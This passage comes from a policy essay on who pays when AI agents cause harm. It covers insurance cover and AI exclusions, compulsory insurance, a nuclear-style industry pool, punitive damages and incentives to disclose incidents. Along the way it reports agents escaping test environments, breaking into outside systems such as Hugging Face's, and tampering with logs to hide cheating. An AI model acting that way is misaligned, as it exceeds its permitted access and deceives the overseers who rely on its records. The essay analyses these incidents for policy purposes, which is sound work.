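on the dollar. The suppliers' real claims would be much smaller, because they could rent the computers to somebody else, but even without them the victims would get only 13 cents. Anthropic's owners stand to lose more than $131 billion, since a disaster would also destroy the value of their shares. That strengthens the deterrent, but victims can't collect profits that the company will now never make.

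Large companies sometimes can't cover their liabilities. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting to owe more than $30 billion over wildfires linked to its equipment. The trust that compensated the victims paid about 70% of the value of their claims.

### Which insurance policies might pay

Insurance can add to what victims collect. The insurer takes a yearly premium and pays for covered losses up to an agreed limit. A business usually holds several policies, each for a different kind of loss. In the supermarket example, the wholesaler lost $8 million worth of food, $12 million in repairs and $80 million in profit. Several policies might respond:

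| Policy | What it usually covers | What it might pay for here | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury and physical damage to outsiders, and wrongs such as defamation | The spoiled food | Standard forms don't count data as tangible property, and the insurer may have excluded AI |
| Cyber | Data breaches, system recovery, lost business and legal costs | Repairs and lost profit, under the wholesaler's own policy | The limit may be far below $92 million |
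| Errors and omissions | Claims that a professional service or a piece of software failed | The wholesaler's claim against the developer | The insurer may have excluded AI |
| Directors and officers | Claims against managers over how they ran the company | A suit by the developer's shareholders | It pays nothing to the wholesaler |

The cyber policy is the most useful of these to the wholesaler, because cyber insurers expect to cover unauthorised access and the agent logged in with a password that nobody had given it. Cover is less certain when an agent does damage with access that its owner gave it on purpose. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases of PocketOS, a software company. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to show how uncertain a claim can be. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the specialist insurer Armilla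 AI, expects cyber policies to pay for some losses caused by agents, but says the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker" (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026).

A victim's own insurance can also lead to a lawsuit. An insurer that has paid the wholesaler can usually sue the supermarket and the developer in the wholesaler's place. Hugging Face had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but an insurer that had paid out $50 million would be more likely to sue.

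### The new AI exclusions

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered harm from it by default. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). It follows the pattern of "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary property and casualty policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

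The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products or finished work, so it matters most to sellers of AI-powered goods.

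The wording is broad. Lyons reports that the definition covers any machine-learning model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including computer code. The supermarket seems unlikely to avoid the exclusion by arguing that its agent took an action and didn't create content, because ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, whatever the AI was doing at the time. American courts often read "arising out of" to require only a loose connection.

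It is hard to tell how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, did not know in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them and expected most kinds of policy to end up with some version. She also thought insurers had reason to hold back, because customers who use AI everywhere will not want a policy that excludes it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most of the affected businesses had not checked their cover.

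The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It rules out claims over any use or development of AI, and even over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A policy with this exclusion would be of little use to an AI developer, because nearly everything the company does involves developing AI.

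Cyber insurers, by contrast, have more often clarified how existing policy wording applies to AI than added exclusions, according to Claims Journal, which interviewed eight executives as well as analysts. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI caused it. But some insurers were discussing an exclusion for events in which a single model causes losses at many companies at once, the kind of event that would do the most damage.

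Insurers have good reason to fear such events. An insurer can cover 10,000 houses against fire because they rarely all burn at the same time. If 10,000 businesses run agents on the same model, and an update makes it delete files, the businesses may all claim in the same week. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes a whole production run of faulty goods, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

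The gap in coverage may be modest for the harm AI agents have done so far. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen by then, but it distinguishes these losses from catastrophic risks.

### Specialist policies and the developers' own cover

Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies written for AI, according to Claims Journal. These cover problems such as a model performing worse than promised, making things up or infringing copyright, which are mostly commercial problems and differ from a break-in at a stranger's company. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor all of a client's agents, block bad actions before they happen and take on the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). The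 combination is sensible, but the $10 million Harbor raised would cover only a tenth of the wholesaler's loss, so it will need much larger insurers behind it.

In October 2025, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had obtained as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. People disputed the figure at the time, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since. If the figure is roughly right, three accidents like the wholesaler's would use up the cover. According to the policy site EconoFact, some AI companies have considered "self-insuring", or setting aside investors' money to pay claims. This doesn't increase a company's wealth, but it would help victims if the money were in a separate fund that the company couldn't spend on chips and its suppliers couldn't seize.

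Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The filing also warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed rising costs for directors and officers insurance and some indemnities with no upper limit. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

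The size of the insurance market supports this warning, even though companies include such warnings in their filings partly to make it harder for investors to sue later. Claims Journal cites Munich Re's estimate that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. The Binance theft alone equaled more than 40% of that. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025, but that money must also cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes.

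### Compulsory insurance

As one remedy, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and requiring them to insure against that liability. The liability would be capped. It would also be exclusive, so victims would claim only against the developer and would not have to work out how to divide the fault between the developer and a deployer.

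Insurance could restore the missing incentive because the developer would pay for the risk every year, rather than only after a disaster. If the developer with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm had to insure all of it, the premium would be at least $10 billion. The developer would then have reason to spend $3 billion on the precaution that removed the risk, as long as the insurer noticed and cut the premium.

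One could object that no insurer can sell a policy that large, so a law requiring one would amount to a ban on advanced AI. Congress could require less cover, but developers would then have less reason to take precautions. Suppose the law required $50 billion of cover on top of the developer's own $200 billion. The fair premium would be $500 million, raising the developer's expected cost from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The developer would still skip the precaution, because it costs $3 billion.

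Trout makes another argument that applies even to a modest requirement. When several developers each estimate how dangerous a new model is, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overvalued the prize. An insurer with money at stake would provide a second opinion. Insurers can make the same mistake, however, because the cheapest quote tends to come from the insurer that has overlooked a risk.

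Insurance may also make a company careless, since somebody else pays for its mistakes. According to Shavell, compulsory insurance improves safety if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and charge accordingly. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the customer does, and the requirement may reduce safety.

### An industry pool on the nuclear model

Nuclear power faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor might cause. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought $60 million of private cover per plant, the government promised up to $500 million more, and liability was capped at the total.

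The industry has since taken over the government's share. The operator of a large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the scheme has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, paying no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set these contributions in 2023 and adjusts them for inflation every five years. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the money available for one accident is

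$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

Liability is capped at that amount. If losses exceed it, the act commits Congress to consider what else to do for the victims, but it doesn't guarantee them anything. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

The private insurance has been enough so far. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the other operators contributed nothing. An accident as costly as Fukushima would have exceeded what the scheme could pay. Japan's government estimates that the 2011 disaster cost more than 23 trillion yen, or roughly $150 billion, about nine times the American pool.

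A pool for AI would have far fewer members. Five leading developers could raise $16.3 billion by paying $3.3 billion each, which they could probably afford. Raising $1 trillion would take $200 billion from each. The contributions would at least give them a reason to watch one another. The nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants in 1979, after Three Mile Island showed that one company's accident could damage them all. But those operators mostly served different regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show a rival how they train their models.

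Copying the nuclear cap would be a mistake. A typical utility in the 1950s could not have paid much more than the cap, so the cap did little to reduce what it stood to lose. A developer with $200 billion can pay far more than $16.3 billion. In the trillion-dollar example, a cap at that level would cut the developer's expected loss from $2 billion to $163 million, giving it less reason to be careful than it has today. Supporters of a cap argue that insurers need to know their maximum possible loss to set a price. Congress could address that concern by capping what the pool pays while keeping the developer liable up to the value of everything it owns.

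The government could also promise to pay whatever the pool can't. It does something similar for terrorism, which many insurers excluded after the attacks of September 2001. Under a 2002 law that Congress has renewed several times, the Treasury pays 80% of insurers' terrorism losses above a certain level, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year for the Treasury and insurers. A similar backstop for AI would ensure that victims got some compensation. It would also move part of the risk to taxpayers, which Bessent has said the government will not do. But taxpayers already carry some of this risk, because no government could refuse all help after a disaster that bankrupted the company responsible. A formal scheme could at least charge developers in advance for the risk taxpayers bear.

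### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's 2024 paper on tort law suggests making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a small accident that revealed a much larger risk comes to court, Weil would have the developer pay for the harm it did, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it might have caused. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

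In the trillion-dollar example, the developer can pay for only $200 billion of the harm, so it ignores an expected loss of

0.01 × $800 billion = $8 billion.

Suppose the same careless practice also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident that exposes the problem. If a court then ordered the developer to pay

$8 billion ÷ 0.10 = $80 billion

in punitive damages, the developer would expect to lose $8 billion that way, and the gap would close. It could afford the $80 billion, because the disaster hasn't happened and the company is still rich.

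The Constitution is a serious obstacle to such large punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages would rarely be lawful. Nine times $50 million is $450 million, which would add only $45 million to the developer's expected loss, or about half a percent of the shortfall. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

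A defender of the proposal can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But that scheme threatened the people who were suing, so the case supports the proposal less than it first appears to. A legislature might do better to impose the same sum as a civil fine. This would avoid the rule about harm to people outside the case, but constitutional limits on excessive fines would still apply.

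The calculation also requires a judge or jury to decide how likely the catastrophe was. Experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and a tenfold error would turn $80 billion into $8 billion or $800 billion. Weil could reply that ignoring the risk amounts to estimating it at zero, which is surely wrong too. That fairly answers the claim that courts should do nothing, but it doesn't make any particular figure reliable.

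The proposal also fails if nobody sues over the smaller accident. The Hugging Face breach is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, and it produced no claim for damages.

Insurers are unlikely to pay punitive damages. ISO's January 2026 filing included a new exclusion for them (PropertyCasualty360, 2025), and some states, including California, already forbid insurance against them. This is an advantage for Weil's purposes, because the developer itself would bear the whole cost.

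### Whether insurers can act as safety inspectors

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers would do some of the work of a regulator. An article on LawAI's website uses fire insurance to explain why they might. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but isn't rewarded for that and so spends too little on fire safety. A company that insures the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to pay for fire safety than any one owner. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts a similar benefit if companies adopt safer practices to earn lower premiums and those practices then become industry standards.

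Inspection by insurers has worked well for steam boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered and refused to insure dangerous ones. The engineers could recognize a failing boiler by examining it, and one boiler rarely caused another to explode.

Cyber insurance is a closer parallel to AI, and its results are mixed. For years insurers sold cyber cover based on short questionnaires. After heavy losses to ransomware, they raised prices steeply (the broker Marsh found that American prices more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021), and many began to require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a code as well as a password. That probably made many businesses safer, but insurers often relied on the customer's word that the protections were in place. In 2022 Travelers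 asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had falsely said it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. Travelers found this out only after a ransomware attack.

The cyber checklists may not help much with agents. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, wants to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the claim, and the percentage depends on what counts as an AI incident. The general point is still plausible, because multi-factor authentication can't stop an agent that its owner has already logged in.

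An insurer that wanted to inspect a leading developer properly would need people who could test unreleased models and read internal logs. It could hire an outside evaluator such as METR and make access a condition of the policy. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, gives reasons to doubt that many insurers would do this. An insurer that pays for safety research can't easily stop its competitors from using the results, and it often has cheaper ways to protect itself, such as raising the premium or excluding the risk, as with the AI exclusions of 2026.

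Even a diligent insurer would concentrate on the losses it has to pay for. If it has sold a developer $300 million of cover, a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster costs it

0.01 × $300 million = $3 million

in expectation, exactly as much as a 1% chance of a $300 million accident. It would have no financial reason to spend more than $3 million on preventing either. Its inspectors might still catch the careless testing that could lead to both, but a policy limit makes an insurer indifferent to the size of a catastrophe in the same way that bankruptcy does for the developer.

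## Whether the threat of liability brings incidents to light or hides them

Insurers, regulators and victims can act only on incidents they know about, and often only the developer has a full record of what its AI agent did. Liability gives the developer a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about any that happen, because a company that reports its own incident tells the victim whom to sue and hands over much of the evidence.

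### Why a company might keep quiet

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and wipes some files at a small manufacturer, which blames its own staff. The developer later works out what happened. If it comes forward, it will owe $12 million in damages and an $8 million fine. If it stays silent, there is a 25% chance that somebody traces the damage to it anyway. It would then owe the same $20 million plus a penalty, F, for hiding the incident. Coming forward is cheaper only if

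$20 million < 0.25 × ($20 million + F),

so F must be more than $60 million. If the agency waives its fine for companies that report, coming forward costs $12 million, and any F above $28 million is enough. Better detection does even more. If the chance of somebody tracing the damage rises to 50%, F needs to exceed only $20 million, without any waiver.

In practice F is often zero, because American law rarely requires a company to tell a stranger that it has harmed them. Every state has a law about notifying people when their personal data is stolen, but the duty falls on the organisation that held the data, not on the intruder.

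Keeping quiet about an incident is legally riskier once investigators are asking questions. In 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, learned that hackers had taken data on 57 million people. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. His case is relevant to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic because the FTC has demanded documents about security incidents from both companies.

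Fear of lawsuits also affects what companies write down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers handling a breach often tell the technical investigators not to recommend improvements, and restrict who inside the company may see the findings. The lawyers do this to keep the material out of court, but the company then learns less from the breach.

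In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell show that a duty to disclose can discourage a company from investigating its own products, because it would have to reveal any risks it found. The same holds under negligence. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference in their model, because the company pays for the harm regardless of what it knew. But the model assumes that victims can identify the company responsible, which the Philadelphia police were unable to do.

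Lawsuits can also expose what a company has hidden. Around 2013, an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Chevrolet discovered that General Motors had changed the design of a faulty ignition switch without changing the part number. General Motors settled the family's case confidentially, but the following year it recalled 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The regulator had missed the defect for years, but the family, as plaintiffs, had a reason to pay for an expert. The settlement could still have kept the expert's findings secret.

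Companies that admit mistakes can also face fewer lawsuits than they fear. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters, though malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. Hugging Face's friendly response to OpenAI is consistent with this, but a victim that had lost $100 million might be less forgiving.

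### From the October warning to the November recommendation

The White House's Super Intelligence Force first tried pressure, telling developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately, though it named no penalty. By the time the force met on Thursday 12 November, its members were also discussing incentives.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) relies on an administration statement. It reports that Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. It also reports, as a separate topic, that the group discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers to disclose weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) also treats the two topics separately and gives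 banks, energy firms and emergency services as examples of the providers.

According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the force also recommended that federal agencies give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. Published accounts disagree about whom this would help. CSIS gives the fullest account, in a newsletter summarised by Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), and describes the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. The force also wanted clearer reporting rules with less duplication, and more protection for critical infrastructure operators from punitive action by regulators.

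*IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, gives nearly the opposite account, in which agencies should go easy on AI companies whose models carry out attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* also names AI companies as the beneficiaries, and calls the recommendation a reversal of the October warning. Emergent sells software for building apps, and its article says the meeting was on a Thursday but dates it to 14 November, a Saturday.

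CSIS is probably right. According to CSIS, the force reasoned that existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date because AI has made attacks harder to stop. That is a good reason not to fine a hospital that met the old standard and was hacked anyway, but not to forgive a developer whose agent did the hacking. This reading also fits the statement that Reuters describes. On this reading, the force did not reverse its position, because the October warning was aimed at developers and the November recommendation at the organisations under attack.

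The line between the two groups is not always clear, because a developer can also be a victim. In the outage of 4 July, OpenAI was both the attacker's operator and the target. CSIS's account does not clearly exclude a report about that outage, so a developer could try to claim the same flexibility.

Private lawsuits could continue even if agencies followed the CSIS recommendation, which mentions only regulatory and administrative action. A federal agency can decline to use its own powers, but it can't cancel someone else's claim. If a hospital reported a hack and its regulator waived the fine, patients and state attorneys general could still sue over the stolen records. The recommendation doesn't bind federal agencies, so each would have to decide what to do with it.

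Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. If flexibility means only that an agency will hold off for the 12 months, until late 2027, a company that reports an incident this winter gives the agency evidence to use later. A cautious lawyer would want a written promise that anything reported during the period stays protected after it ends.

### The federal reporting plans

Michael's standards are the part of the federal effort that deals directly with developers. The administration had apparently not published them by 6 December. Emergent reports that officials are drafting them with the companies that signed the White House accord, and that Clayton suggested more companies could join. If this is accurate, the companies that will have to report incidents are helping to decide what counts as one. They know the most about the subject, but they also have an interest in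 a narrow definition.

Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also said the government would publish before the end of November an overview of the laws that apply to American AI labs, according to Newsroom America. The overview would help anyone trying to work out what a developer must already report.

The voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October at least provides a shared vocabulary. But a developer that reports an event as a "super intelligence control incident" rather than a near miss has admitted in writing that it lost control of its agent, and a plaintiff's lawyer could read that admission to a jury. Unless the report has some protection, developers' lawyers will push for the milder label.

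CISA would normally be the obvious agency to collect reports from companies, but it is not on the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency already has relationships with those operators, and a bank that has just been hacked is more likely to call someone it knows.

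The information the government should require depends on how it plans to use it. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues for tying reporting requirements to particular public purposes. If an AI agent finds a new way to escape a test, other developers need to know the method within hours, but not whose agent it was. An investigator needs the company's name and internal messages but can wait a month for them. A single form that asks for everything will probably arrive late because the company's lawyers will review it first.

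In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung of the research group GovAI and colleagues proposed that developers share safety-critical information with other companies and civil society as well as governments. That would spread warnings faster, but it would also give more people information they could pass to a plaintiff. The case for wide sharing is therefore strongest when a report contains technical details and little about who made which decision.

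In July Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. A 2024 bill that he sponsored with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, would have created a public database of voluntary reports. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a reporting programme that a House Armed Services subcommittee has drafted for the Defense Department. The programme would let soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors make protected disclosures about AI incidents and weaknesses. The draft emphasises reporting in good faith but does not make clear who would have to report. Covering subcontractors is sensible, because an outside partner built the tests in which Claude got into four other organisations' systems.

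### The 2015 information-sharing law

The federal government already protects companies that share some kinds of security information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them monitor their networks for attacks without breaking wiretap and surveillance rules. Companies that follow the act's procedures can't be sued for sharing technical details of a threat with one another or with the government. Sharing those details with one another doesn't break antitrust law either, and regulators can't use what the government receives to punish a company's lawful activities.

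The law probably covers information about how an agent got past a security control, so OpenAI could tell Google how its agents escaped in July without risking a lawsuit over the conversation. Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in, because the law protects only the act of sharing. This makes the law a useful model for AI, since it removes a legal risk of disclosing an incident without reducing liability for the incident itself.

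The law may expire on 11 December 2026, when its current extension ends, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Congress let it lapse in the autumn of 2025 and has since kept it going with short extensions. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a coalition of 35 industry groups wants the protections extended. The groups hope to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, but *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described a standoff that had lasted more than a year. As of 6 December, Congress does not appear to have agreed on a long renewal.

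If the law lapses again, new warnings from companies would not be protected, though information shared before the deadline still would be. Companies could then become more cautious within a week, even though a task force wants them to speak more freely.

### What delayed the disclosures of 2026

Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The two best-documented cases suggest a cause for the delays other than companies hiding incidents.

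Anthropic did not know it had anything to report for the first 72 days of its 81- or 82-day delay over the Philadelphia tip. OpenAI went public the day after it connected its test with the breach at Hugging Face. A promise of immunity could have shortened Anthropic's delay by at most nine or ten days and OpenAI's by one. Searching the records sooner could have saved much more time.

However, these cases can't show how often companies conceal incidents, since a successfully concealed incident never appears in the figures. The incidents that outsiders found first, such as the hijacking of RubyGems by OpenAI's agents, are more worrying. Either OpenAI knew before the researchers did and chose not to say so, or its monitoring was poor. A safe harbour would help with concealment but not with poor monitoring.

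The same cases show why a reporting duty needs a sensible threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. California found that the Hugging Face breach fell below this threshold.

Under the act, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

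The remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, comes closest. OpenAI's agents interfered with logs to hide their cheating, but the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym tested hacking ability, not honesty, so that exception may not have applied. Experts could argue for a long time about whether the breach made a catastrophe materially more likely.

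California's binding duty to report therefore didn't cover the most serious known incident of the year, while the federal guidance from October would classify such an incident but requires nobody to report it. The easiest fix would be for California to drop the physical-injury requirement for cases where an agent enters an outsider's system. Anthropic would not have missed the 15-day deadline in the case of the Philadelphia tip, because the 15 days begin at discovery.

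### Aviation's confidential reports

Supporters of a safe harbour for AI often point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

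The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting near misses, and handed it to NASA in 1976 because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that couldn't take away their licences. NASA removes identifying details before analysing a report. The FAA can still find that a pilot who files within ten days broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

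The scheme has succeeded in attracting reports. NASA has received more than two million, now about 100,000 a year, and says that it has never revealed who filed one. The scheme's effect on safety is harder to measure. Flying in the United States became far safer over the same decades, but engines, cockpit instruments and training also improved. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

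Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Voluntary reports and FAA data had recorded close encounters between helicopters and airliners there for years, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route. The National Transportation Safety Board counted more than 15,000 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024 in which the aircraft came within about a nautical mile of each other.

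The aviation scheme would be hard to copy for AI. A pilot usually knows that they have made a mistake, whereas a developer may have to search millions of transcripts to find one. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are so few leading developers that competitors could often guess whose agent had escaped. The FAA's promise covers licences and fines, which are the main worry for a pilot who broke a rule without hurting anyone. A developer's main worry may be a lawsuit from the victim, which no regulator can waive.

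### A safe harbour for AI developers

The case for protecting developers is strongest for near misses. Nobody outside OpenAI had a legal claim over most of the warning signs its staff saw before the July breach, so a confidential reporting scheme would have taken little from any victim. Through it, other developers could have learned that agents were escaping their test environments.

Protection from paying for actual harm is much harder to justify. It would weaken the reason to prevent accidents, and a careless company could avoid paying for harm just by reporting it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, makes a related objection in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* to a proposal by some senators to limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. The group finds it perverse to do this just as AI is making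 data less secure. Immunity in return for a report would also conflict with Bessent's principle, since it is still a liability exemption.

Congress has already protected some incident reports without shielding the conduct they describe. A 2022 law directs CISA to make critical infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Nobody can sue an operator for filing the report, and neither the report nor drafts written solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in a trial. Courts can still examine everything else the operator knows. The duty to report depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline. The law also covers only the organisations under attack, not the developers of the agents attacking them.

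Extending this arrangement to developers would remove their most sensible reason for not reporting incidents. They would still have some reason to stay quiet when the victim didn't know whom to blame, so the law would also need a penalty for failing to report. Under such a law, OpenAI could have told the government about the alert of 27 June knowing that its report would never be used as evidence in court. Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in two weeks later and asked for the logs.
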